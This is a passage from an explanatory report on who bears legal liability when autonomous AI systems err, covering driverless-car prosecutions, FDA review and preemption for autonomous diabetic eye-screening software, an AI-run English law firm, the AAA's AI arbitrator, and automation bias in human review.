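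The one well-known prosecution over a death followed a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. If no one had been at the wheel, the company would have been the only party they could consider charging.

Texas's new offense wouldn't fill the gap. It punishes a company that runs a commercial driverless service without authorization, with each day counting as a separate offense, but an authorized company doesn't commit it when its car kills somebody. Florida's 2019 law exempts fully autonomous vehicles from the duty people have to give information and render aid after a crash, according to a summary published by the Florida Senate. Software can't give first aid, but a state could require the company to call for help at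 once and stay on the line.

Prosecutors have had more success charging companies over what they say after a crash. The pedestrian in the Cruise crash survived, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report about it. Britain's Act also makes it an offense for a company to give the government false safety information or withhold what it should have disclosed, and the penalties rise sharply if somebody then dies or is seriously injured. Senior managers can be liable too. But a company that disclosed everything honestly would not commit that offense, even if its software killed someone. Prosecutors would have to use the general law on corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross failure in how senior management ran the company.

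## The autonomous eye examination and the medical device rules

A robotaxi company needs a state's permission to operate, but the maker of a diagnostic device needs permission from the FDA. The agency reviews some devices much more strictly than others, and patients usually find it harder to sue over a device that went through the strictest review.

The clearest case of a device taking over a professional's task is an eye examination for people with diabetes. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that often causes no symptoms until the patient's sight is at risk. Specialists usually recommend an examination every year, but fewer than half of American patients keep to the schedule. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that does the examination in an ordinary doctor's office. It was the first autonomous diagnostic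 device in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore.

### Four photographs and two answers

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a special camera. One part of the software checks whether the photographs are sharp, well exposed and aimed at the right area, and prompts for new ones if they aren't. It may also recommend drops to widen the patient's pupils. Another part looks for signs that eye doctors have long relied on, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. The software then combines these findings into one result.

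Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore* (2025), a sales flyer, describes the two results a clinic can get. A positive result means the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. After a negative result, she should repeat the test in a year. The report goes straight into her health record, and no clinician has to look at the photographs.

Insurers pay for the test under billing code 92229, which took effect in 2021 and covers on-the-spot analysis by software, so a clinic can charge for a diagnosis that no person made. A neighboring code covers photographs that a physician interprets remotely.

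The authorization covers only adults 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The federal rules for this type of software, in the eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require a warning that the software provides "a screening diagnosis only" and that patients need follow-up care. The label must also warn clinics not to use it to screen for other diseases.

### What the trial found

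The FDA based its decision partly on a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where existing staff operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same patients' eyes and scanned their retinas for swelling. A reading center in Wisconsin graded the photographs without using the software, and its grades served as the correct answers.

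The researchers could compare the two for 819 patients.

| | Reading center found more than mild disease | Reading center found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 |

The software's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it flagged, was 87.2 percent after a statistical adjustment, above the preset target of 85 percent. Its specificity, the share of other patients it correctly passed, was 90.7 percent, above the preset target of 82.5 percent. Sensitivity beat its target only narrowly, and its plausible range, 81.8 to 91.2 percent, extended below that target.

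For a patient, the more useful figure is how often a negative result is wrong. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people with a negative result, about 4 percent, had disease that a specialist should have seen. Most of these cases were less advanced. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most severe form, in which fragile new vessels grow in the eye. Of the 238 people with a positive result, 65 didn't need the referral.

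Specialists also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes found 33 to 73 percent of the disease that the same grading standard revealed. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is loose, but the software is probably better than a quick look by a specialist.

The trial's analysis left out 73 patients who had completed the procedures. For 40 of them, the reading center's grade was missing. When the researchers assumed that the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity fell to 80.7 percent. For the other 33, the software rejected the photographs as too poor to give a result. Ten of those 33 had disease, and a clinic that treated "no result" as a negative result would send them home.

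### Eight years of use

The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Its competitors are Eyenuk, which won clearance for its EyeArt software in 2020, and AEYE Health. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported three studies of AEYE's software in more than 1,200 patients. Digital Diagnostics has also tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one photograph of each eye, at eight primary care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* notes that this camera captures less of the retina.

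The 2018 trial is still the main evidence for the original product's accuracy. The company updated the software in 2021. Innolitics' *K203629* (2021), a summary of the FDA filing, lists no new clinical data. The company relied on the earlier trial, software tests, and a study in which untrained operators took good enough photographs.

On Digital Diagnostics' product page, *LumineticsCore*, a physician at the hospital group OSF HealthCare reports that nearly a quarter of the group's patients tested positive. If the software is as accurate there as it was in the trial, about 189 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The software would catch 165 of them, miss 24 and refer another 75 people unnecessarily.

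That can still be a large improvement for patients who would otherwise have had no examination. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, quotes Grayson Armstrong, an ophthalmologist at Mass General Brigham, on health disparities that persist even in Boston, a city with many doctors. A referral only helps if the patient acts on it, and LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist appointment as the comparison group.

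Missed cases hardly appear in the official record. At the rates above, if 1,000 clinics each tested 100 patients a year, the software would miss disease in about 2,400 people annually. The FDA's *TPLC*, a public listing of reviews and problems for each type of device, contains one adverse event report for all products of this type. That report, from 2025, concerns glaucoma, an eye disease the software doesn't look for. In the trial, the software had already passed six patients with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma. Misses may go unreported because a patient whose sight worsens two years after a negative result may never connect the two, and the clinic may not see a miss within the published error rate as a malfunction.

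### What the maker has promised

Abràmoff has argued for years that a company should be liable for the errors of its autonomous diagnostic system, but that a doctor should stay liable when software only assists her. His company has said that it carries malpractice insurance. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the arrangement as a contractual liability that the manufacturer assumes in place of clinicians, and calls it "innovative but exceptional."

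The AMA has supported this position since 2019. Its policy holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it through insurance and in their agreements with users. Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* welcomed this approach. In November 2023 the AMA's board approved broader AI principles that also address liability.

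This arrangement benefits both sides. The AMA's members avoid blame for misdiagnoses based on photographs they never read. The company removes a strong reason for clinics not to buy its product, since few family doctors would accept liability for a diagnosis they aren't trained to make.

The promise covers the software's result when the clinic uses the device as its label directs. It presumably excludes harm from testing someone already diagnosed with retinopathy, from glaucoma, which the software doesn't test for, or from a clinic's failure to pass on a positive result. It also leaves open whether an ordinary missed case counts. The company could argue that a device with a published sensitivity of 87 percent performs as described when it misses about one in eight patients with the disease. On that view, the promise would cover only unusual failures, and most people with a missed diagnosis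 would get nothing from it.

The company makes this promise in its contract with the clinic. Like Mercedes' statements about Drive Pilot, it isn't made to the person who may be hurt. A patient would probably sue both the company and the clinic, and the clinic would then ask the company to pay. No court appears to have ruled on the arrangement, so its limits are uncertain.

Digital Diagnostics' *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations, and costs* (2023) announced a paper on these subjects by Abràmoff, the company's founder, and co-authors from Stanford and Harvard. The paper is a serious attempt at the problem, but it doesn't bind a court, and the company can change its contracts.

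### Why stricter review can block a lawsuit

A new device can reach the American market by one of three main routes:

- **Clearance**, under section 510(k), requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.
- **De Novo** classification is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no equivalent. The FDA sets conditions, called special controls, that later devices of the same type must also meet.
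- **Premarket approval** is for the riskiest devices. The maker must give the FDA evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and needs permission for later changes that affect safety.

H.R. 238, the bill on AI prescribing, would accept software that had taken any of these routes to market. The route matters in court because federal law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to," the federal ones. A verdict for an injured patient can count as a state requirement because it effectively requires the maker to design or label the product differently.

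The Supreme Court first applied this rule in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker that had failed. It let the patient's claims go ahead because the pacemaker had only gone through clearance, in which the FDA compared it with an older device and did not require a particular design. A jury's verdict would therefore not contradict any FDA requirement. The Court noted that the FDA spent about 20 hours on an average clearance and 1,200 on an approval.

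*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, so the FDA had approved its specific design and label, and the maker could not change them without permission. The Court held that the patient's claims over the design and label were therefore preempted. As the Congressional Research Service (2013) summarizes the two cases, a patient's ability to sue can depend on how the device reached the market.

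This is odd for the patient, who gets a better-tested device but loses most of her claims if it injures her, and no federal fund compensates her instead. The Court reasoned in *Riegel* that a jury sees the patient a device hurt but not the patients it helped, so the FDA is better placed to weigh the harms against the benefits. That argument is reasonable for a device's design but weaker for harm the FDA didn't foresee, which is a particular concern with software that is used on new kinds of patients and with new cameras after its review. Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University, argues that if the FDA cannot reasonably reduce the risks of AI devices, injured patients should be able to rely on product liability.

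Some claims survive premarket approval. A patient can sue if the maker broke an FDA requirement and the same conduct also broke a traditional state-law duty. Judges call this a "narrow gap," and recent cases show how few patients' claims qualify. In February 2026 a federal court in New Mexico dismissed an entire suit over an approved spinal stimulator, according to *Hardly a Shock* (2026) by Reed Smith, a firm that defends manufacturers. A month later, a New York court dismissed the main product liability claims over a child's cochlear implant that had allegedly let in fluid, but left three negligence counts standing, according to the firm's *The Narrow Gap Is Not Wide Enough for Wieder* (2026).

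The Supreme Court strengthened *Riegel* in June 2026 with *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. It ruled 7 to 2 that federal law preempted a claim that the label should have warned of cancer, because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved a label without that warning. Reed Smith's *More on Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) stresses that new evidence after the approval made no difference. For an approved diagnostic device, this probably means that a patient couldn't sue the maker for failing to warn of a weakness that emerged only in use, such as poor results in people with cataracts. The ruling doesn't reopen *Lohr*, and the same firm's *Recent FDA Development Warrants Revisiting Tampon Preemption* acknowledges that applying *Durnell* to cleared devices would require a direct challenge to *Lohr*.

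### Where De Novo falls

IDx-DR entered the market through De Novo, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that route blocks lawsuits. Lower courts have reached different results. *A de novo Look at the FDA's de novo Classification Process* (Ringel and Kenneally, 2023) describes two courts that declined to find preemption early in a case. In one, the judge found that the special controls for a device expressed general concerns rather than requirements specific to that product.

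The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana took the opposite view in July 2024 in *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.* Katelyn Dickson, who had diabetes, crashed her car when her blood sugar dropped, and she alleged that her Dexcom glucose monitor had failed to alert her. Judge James Cain held that the monitor's special controls, which the FDA had by then written into its regulations, were federal requirements. Because Dickson didn't allege that Dexcom had broken them, he held that her design and warning claims were preempted. Tauber (2024), a defense lawyer, calls this the first such ruling for a De Novo device. Tauber reports that the judge let Dickson try again on the warning claim but later dismissed it because she hadn't shown sufficient new information about the risk.

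Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, predict, though not with certainty, that the Supreme Court would side with patients on De Novo devices. They also think it should, because the threat of lawsuits makes manufacturers bear the cost of the risks they create and provides a backstop for new technology. Their prediction predates *Durnell*, which suggests that the current Court reads preemption clauses broadly.

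For eye software, Dexcom's argument would be strong against some claims and weak against others. The glucose monitor's rules set performance levels that its studies had to meet. The rules for retinal software require the maker to measure sensitivity and specificity but set no minimum for either, so a claim that the software should have been more accurate doesn't obviously conflict with them. The labeling rules are more detailed and include specific warnings. If a patient argues that the maker should have added another warning, a court that followed *Dickson* might well hold that claim preempted.

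The 2021 update complicates this further because it went through ordinary clearance. One of the two company executives interviewed in AdvaMed's *The Insight Series* (2026) calls the system "cleared by the FDA," which is accurate for that version. Under *Lohr*, a patient tested with that version should keep most of her claims. But the special controls apply to every product of the type, including cleared ones, so the company could still make Dexcom's argument.

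### Software that never reaches the FDA

Some medical software isn't legally a device at all. Congress created an exemption in 2016 for software that helps clinicians make decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by a law firm, sets out the four conditions. The software must:

1. not analyze medical images, or signals from tests and monitors
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's records or published studies
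3. give recommendations to a health care professional, not to the patient
4. let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

LumineticsCore fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs. It would also fail the fourth, since its purpose is to make the judgment so that the clinic does not have to.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally fell outside the exemption. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the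 2022 version added conditions that Congress never wrote, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation."

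The exemption moves responsibility to the doctor. To avoid FDA review, a manufacturer must build and describe its product on the assumption that a doctor makes the decision. If a patient sues, the manufacturer can use that description to argue that the doctor should have caught the error. The doctor may never have agreed to this division of responsibility, and may not know whether the software she uses has been through FDA review.

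A single recommendation makes a doctor's position harder because it gives her less reason to compare alternatives, as a drafted refusal does for an insurer's reviewer. The reasons shown on the screen help if she has time to read them and knows enough to disagree.

The exemption suits software with a narrow, checkable task but fits poorly with generative AI that can discuss almost any condition. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that federal health officials are considering rules for generative devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over them.

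### When no clinician reads the result

Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states follow, a maker of prescription drugs or devices usually has to give an adequate warning only to the doctor, not to the patient. This is because the doctor knows the patient and can weigh the risks for her and explain them. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

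An autonomous test removes part of the reason for this rule. The family doctor orders the examination but doesn't interpret the photographs and can't tell a correct negative from a wrong one. Federal appeals courts refused to apply the rule in a similar situation, where clinics gave polio vaccines without a doctor's individual judgment. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968) and *Reyes v. Wyeth* (1974), they held that the maker had to see that patients received a warning. The Restatement of product liability law likewise calls for direct warnings when the maker has reason to know that clinicians won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

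On this reasoning, the maker of an autonomous eye test might have to tell each patient that the test misses about one case in eight and that she should see an eye doctor if her vision changes. A sentence on the printed report would be enough and would cost almost nothing.

A manufacturer would answer that doctors routinely rely on results they can't check. A family doctor doesn't repeat the chemistry behind a blood test, but she decides whether to order it and what to do next. She can also read the eye examination's published error rate and send a patient with a long history of poor blood sugar control to a specialist regardless of the examination's result. This argument is good for high-risk patients but much weaker for a typical patient without symptoms, whose doctor has no reason to doubt a negative result.

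Even if a court agreed with the patient, preemption could defeat her claim. A state-law duty to print another warning is the kind of additional requirement that the courts in *Riegel* and *Dickson* rejected.

### One missed case, three products

A 58-year-old bus driver with diabetes visits her family doctor, who concludes that she doesn't need to see an eye specialist this year. But she has retinopathy and swelling at the center of her left retina. Nine months later she loses the central vision in that eye and, as a result, her job. An expert will testify that earlier treatment would probably have saved her sight.

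Suppose first that the clinic used cleared software that reads photographs, and it returned a false negative. Under *Lohr*, the patient can sue the manufacturer in most states for a defective design or an inadequate warning. One miss won't prove a defect, because every test with a sensitivity below 100 percent misses some cases. She needs further evidence, such as an image check that accepted a blurred photograph or frequent failures in a particular group of patients. Her claim against the clinic is weak if the staff followed the instructions. If the manufacturer has accepted liability, as Digital Diagnostics has, the clinic will ask it to take responsibility for the claim, and a settlement becomes more likely.

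Suppose the same software had premarket approval. No autonomous eye examination has taken this route, but the FDA could require it of a riskier product. The manufacturer would have had to give the agency much more evidence, so a miss might be less likely. *Riegel* would block her claims that the design or warnings should have been better. She could still sue if the manufacturer had departed from what the FDA approved, for example by installing an unapproved update. Otherwise she might get nothing, unless the manufacturer's promise covered her.

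Exempt software can't read photographs, so the exempt product has to be different. Suppose it searches the driver's records and advises that she can wait another year because she had a normal eye examination 11 months ago. It shows the entry it relied on, but that entry was a vision test for new glasses, and nobody had looked at her retina. The doctor could have opened the entry and seen the mistake, but she accepted the advice. The driver now has a good malpractice claim against the doctor. No FDA requirement blocks a claim against the software company, but the company will say that the doctor had the basis for the recommendation in front of her and made the decision. It may also dispute that its software is a product at all, an argument that the European Union's new product liability directive rules out.

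| | Cleared photo-reading software | Approved photo-reading software | Exempt record-reading software |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review | Equivalence to an earlier device | Safety and effectiveness of this device | None |
| Claim against the maker | Mostly open, if she can prove a defect | Mostly preempted | Open, but the maker will blame the doctor |
| Claim against the doctor | Weak | Weak | Strong |
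| Who probably pays | The maker or its insurer | Perhaps nobody | The doctor's insurer |

A De Novo product would fall somewhere between the first two columns, depending on which court heard the case.

If the clinic kept the photographs, an independent specialist can grade them and say whether the disease was visible. That gives her better evidence than most people in her position, including the nursing home patients in their case against UnitedHealth and the Miami families before their experts recovered Tesla's data. The photographs don't show which other patients the software has missed or whether the company knew, and the manufacturer holds that information.

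This is a serious obstacle with the approved product. To avoid dismissal, the driver has to identify an FDA requirement that the manufacturer broke, and judges usually decide whether she has done so before she can demand any documents. Much of an approval file is confidential, so she could lose a valid claim because the proof was in records she had not yet been allowed to see.

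## An AI law firm and an AI arbitrator

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, a law firm that recovers small unpaid debts and whose software does the client work. Six months later the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering a service in which software drafts the decision in a private dispute. Garfield's clients can hold it responsible for a mistake much as they could any other law firm. The loser of an arbitration usually has no claim against anyone, but this was already true when people did all the drafting.

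### Debt claims by software

Garfield mostly serves small businesses with unpaid invoices. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* lists prices of £2 for a "polite chaser," £7.50 for a formal letter before action, and £50 for the claim form and particulars, which set out the case. The software can guide a client up to trial in the small claims court, and Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm* gives the limit as £10,000. The founders, a former commercial litigator and a quantum physicist (interviewed in the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*), combined a language model with an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people. Debt claims suit that design because the court's forms and deadlines are mostly fixed.

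According to the SRA's announcement, *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm*, the software can't propose case law, since language models often invent cases, and it takes a step only after the client approves it. The SRA also checked how the firm reviews the quality of its work, protects confidential information and avoids conflicts of interest, and it expected closer oversight of claims in the launch phase. Garfield tells customers that it doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services*. A client who pays to bring a hopeless claim may therefore have little ground to blame the firm when it fails. The client's loss is usually limited, because the loser of a small claim rarely has to pay the other side's legal fees.

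The firm won its first trial in May 2026, at Wandsworth County Court in London. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, and the judge dismissed the business's counterclaim. The Law Gazette reported that Garfield prepared the letters and court documents, then hired a junior barrister shortly before the three-hour hearing. The other side had both a solicitor and a barrister (Owens, 2026, *A British AI law firm just won a court case*). The win is thin evidence of quality because it was a single case over an unpaid invoice and a person argued it in court.

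Robbie (2026) reports in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. Taken literally, this fits poorly with the supervision the SRA described, but it may only mean that no solicitor worked on this particular file.

### When the software misses a deadline

Under the SRA's rules, named solicitors are responsible for all of the system's outputs and "for anything that goes wrong." The announcement doesn't identify them, but clients can look up firms and solicitors on the SRA's public register. The SRA can fine the firm, restrict it or withdraw its authorization, and a tribunal can suspend or strike off a solicitor. A single software error would seldom lead to these penalties, since ordinary carelessness is usually not misconduct. Failing to check the system's output is more serious. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for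 Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that English courts treat this as professional negligence that will probably warrant referral to the regulator.

Suppose a supplier has a £9,000 invoice that is almost six years old. The software misreads the year and suggests a polite reminder, which the supplier approves. The six-year limit for contract claims passes, and the debtor no longer has to pay.

The supplier can sue Garfield for professional negligence. English courts value a lost claim by its chance of success, so if the supplier had an 80 percent chance of winning, he would recover about £7,200. Garfield earned £2 from the reminder. The firm might point out that the supplier approved the step, but he only approved a letter, and checking the legal deadline is part of what people hire a law firm to do.

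Garfield has five employees, so its insurance matters more than its own money. The SRA requires every firm to carry insurance, with a minimum of £3 million per claim for a limited company. The insurer must also cover claims for six years after a firm closes. The supplier may not need to sue. He can complain to the firm and, if he is still unhappy after eight weeks, go to the Legal Ombudsman, a free service that can order up to £50,000 in compensation. It accepts complaints only from individuals and very small businesses, so some of Garfield's larger customers would have to go to court.

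Garfield differs from the prescriber cases mainly because the SRA did not waive its rules. In Utah's AI prescription renewals, the state promised not to discipline the named prescriber for the software's work. The SRA instead asked whether an AI service could meet the existing rules, and it kept the firm, its solicitors and its insurer answerable for the result. This was easier because the SRA already regulated firms as well as individuals. American states mostly license individual lawyers and, with Arizona the main exception, do not let nonlawyers own law firms, so a company part-owned by a physicist would have trouble copying Garfield in most states.

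A few solicitors can answer for thousands of letters only if mistakes are rare or the insurer will keep paying. If claims increased, the insurer would probably raise the premium or demand more checks before the SRA noticed a problem.

### How the AI arbitrator drafts an award

In arbitration, the parties agree that a private person will decide their dispute instead of a judge, and courts will enforce that person's decision, called the award. Arbitrators in the United States need no license, so no board can take one away, but the American Arbitration Association (AAA) can drop an arbitrator from its roster.

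The AAA launched its AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025, for construction disputes between two parties who agree to rely on documents alone, without a hearing. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the AAA trained the software on more than 1,500 construction awards. Experts then refined it with labeled examples.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. A subcontractor who wants payment for extra work files online and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process, and if it refuses, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitration. Each side then submits its arguments and evidence, and the software works through them in stages:

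1. It summarizes each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct the summaries.
2. It picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. She must disclose any conflicts of interest, and the AAA replaces her if a party objects to her for bias or another reason the rules allow.
3. It identifies the key issues, which the arbitrator edits, and then analyzes them, with her feedback.
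4. It drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages, attorney's fees and costs.

The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and she signs the final version, which is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. If every step takes the full time allowed, the case lasts about nine weeks, not counting the comment stage.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* web page describes the software as an analytical tool and says that only the human arbitrator decides. Under the rules, however, both parties consent to have the software "make a preliminary decision." The parties never see the software's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the human arbitrator changed.

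As of March 2026, the service had not issued any awards, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Both sides have to opt in, and a company that owes money has little reason to choose a faster process. The AAA now reports that early construction cases finished 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less, but it does not say how many cases there were.

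When Quinn Emanuel's article appeared in May 2026, the service covered only construction disputes. The AAA has since extended it to commercial disputes, still limited to two-party cases decided on documents alone. Commercial contracts vary more than construction claims, so the original 1,500 awards probably prepare it less well for these cases.

### Why a wrong award usually stands

American courts give arbitrators much the same immunity as judges. A party generally can't sue an arbitrator over a decision, however careless it was, and courts extend the protection to organizations that run arbitrations. The 2000 version of the Uniform Arbitration Act, a model state law, includes this immunity. ICCA's *Survey Responses on Arbitrator Immunity* (2026), from an international arbitration council, counts 22 states and the District of Columbia that have adopted it. Another 13 states have an older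 version with no immunity provision, so the courts decide the matter there.

Some places protect arbitrators less. British Columbia's international arbitration law does not protect them when they act in bad faith or intentionally do wrong (Martinez Fraga, 2024).

The AAA also protects itself by contract. Under its AI rules, the parties agree that neither the AAA nor the human arbitrator is liable for "any action or omission" connected to the case, and that they won't call either to testify. The AAA's *Digital Dispute Resolution Center — Additional Terms of Use* (2025) warns that the software may produce incorrect or biased information and that the AAA doesn't monitor its output in real time. The same document promises that "accountability" remains human, but nobody is financially accountable.

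The losing party can ask a court to set the award aside, but the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 allows this only for corruption or fraud, evident partiality, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the parties can't add to these grounds by contract.

Ordinary mistakes are not grounds for overturning an arbitrator's award. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes a case in which an employer and a worker had agreed to bear their own legal fees for some settled counterclaims. The human arbitrator overlooked this and awarded the worker fees without separating out those for the counterclaims. The federal appeals court let the award stand.

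Suppose the subcontractor is owed $90,000 for extra work if he gave written notice within ten days. He gave notice in an email, which is filed as exhibit 14. The software misses the email and drafts an award against him, and the arbitrator signs it. He can't overturn the award, because this is an error of fact, and he can't sue the arbitrator or the AAA. The AAA's rules don't give immunity to the company that supplied the underlying language model, but he has no contract with that company, and product liability rarely covers purely financial losses. He loses the $90,000, just as he would have if an arbitrator working without software had overlooked the email.

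### The award with invented cases

In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (April 2026), a Canadian court set aside an arbitration award because of AI. A privately run care residence in Quebec had claimed CAD 1,225,000 from a public health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the notice of dispute came after a 90-day contractual deadline. Apart from the legal authorities the parties had supplied, the ones he cited did not exist.

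The claimants argued that the arbitrator had got the law wrong, but the court rejected this because even a serious legal error is no ground for annulment in Quebec. It accepted their other argument, that he had not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen him to decide, and the judge concluded that he had handed part of that task to a computer program. The arbitrator told a trade publication that he had written the reasoning himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and failed to check them. If so, the software may have decided nothing, and the court set aside the award because the invented cases made it impossible to trust his reasoning.

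The court ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator. The claimants had another chance to get their money, but they had to repeat the arbitration.

This ground would be harder to use against the AAA's service, because the parties have agreed to let software write the draft. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* suggests that parties who approve AI decision-making will have very little room to challenge the award. They could still object if the arbitrator signed the draft without reading it, because the AAA's rules provide that she will review and validate it. That would be difficult to prove, since the parties never see the draft and the AAA can withhold documents that it considers privileged or confidential.

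American courts have not yet ruled on the issue. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a video game customer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case in 2024, before the AI service existed. A federal judge dismissed his petition in December 2025 because the amount at stake was too small for federal court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, called the claim "iffy," partly because the customer relied on ChatGPT output saying that AI had probably written the award.

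Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, argues that courts could not enforce an award made without a human arbitrator under the 1925 Act, because "arbitrator" then meant a person and grounds for vacating an award, such as corruption, make no sense for software. The law professor Imre Szalai disagrees, and thinks the Act is flexible enough to cover a process that both parties knowingly chose. Evans replies that parties can also agree to be bound by a coin flip, but that doesn't make the result an arbitral award. French law avoids the argument by requiring an arbitrator to be a natural person.

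Evans also objects that nobody takes personal responsibility for an award made by software. The objection has some weight for misconduct, since a human arbitrator can lose her reputation and future work over it, but much less for honest mistakes, for which she is not liable in court.

### Should immunity cover software drafts?

Arbitrators have immunity mainly because every arbitration has a loser. If losers could sue the arbitrator, many would, restarting the dispute with a new defendant, and few people would take the job for a modest fee. Suppose 2 in every 100 awards under the AAA's service were wrong and each cost someone $90,000. Full compensation would average $1,800 a case, or 72 percent of the $2,500 filing cost, before legal fees. The AAA would have to raise its price or close the service, and people with small claims would lose a cheap way to resolve them.

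Drafting with software doesn't obviously change this. Judges keep their immunity when a law clerk writes the first draft, and the parties here knew about the software and agreed to it.

The case against immunity is stronger for the AAA than for the arbitrator. Immunity exists so that a decision-maker can judge a case without fear of the parties. When the AAA chooses training data and tests a program, it is acting more like a manufacturer, and it does so before it knows who the parties will be. A human arbitrator's blind spot affects her own cases, but a fault in the software can affect every case until someone finds it. A party has three months to ask a federal court to set an award aside, so one who discovered a fault in the fourth month would be too late even with valid grounds.

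The AAA's service also weakens the market pressure on arbitrators. Parties in ordinary arbitrations usually have a say in choosing the arbitrator and can avoid one with a poor reputation. In the AAA's service, the software chooses the arbitrator, and the parties can only object. The AAA also wrote the clause that shields it from liability. *Rethinking Arbitrator Immunity*, a 2026 journal article, identifies waivers that institutions impose unilaterally as a gap in the current system.

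On balance, the arbitrator should keep her immunity as long as she actually decides the case. The AAA has a weaker claim to protection for faults in its software, but correcting the award would be fairer than making the AAA pay damages. If it paid the subcontractor his $90,000, the general contractor would keep the same sum because of the error. The AAA's appeal rules already let a panel of arbitrators correct material errors of law and clear errors of fact, but only if both parties agree to use them. Making such appeals standard for software-drafted awards would add some cost and delay, but it would let the subcontractor point to exhibit 14.

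## What human sign-off adds

The arbitrator in the AAA's service signs an award that software drafted, much as doctors sign insurers' refusals and, in the first phase of Utah's pilot, prescription renewals. Lawmakers want human sign-off to catch the software's mistakes and to ensure that someone answers for the ones that get through. Researchers have tested whether it does either, mostly on doctors and on members of the public acting as jurors.

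### Do reviewers catch the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports an early example from medicine, in which incorrect software prompts led some mammogram readers to miss cancers they had found unaided.

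In a later experiment that both works describe, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, presumably far more than a hospital would tolerate. The experiment measures how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion, but it gives little evidence of how often they would see one in practice.

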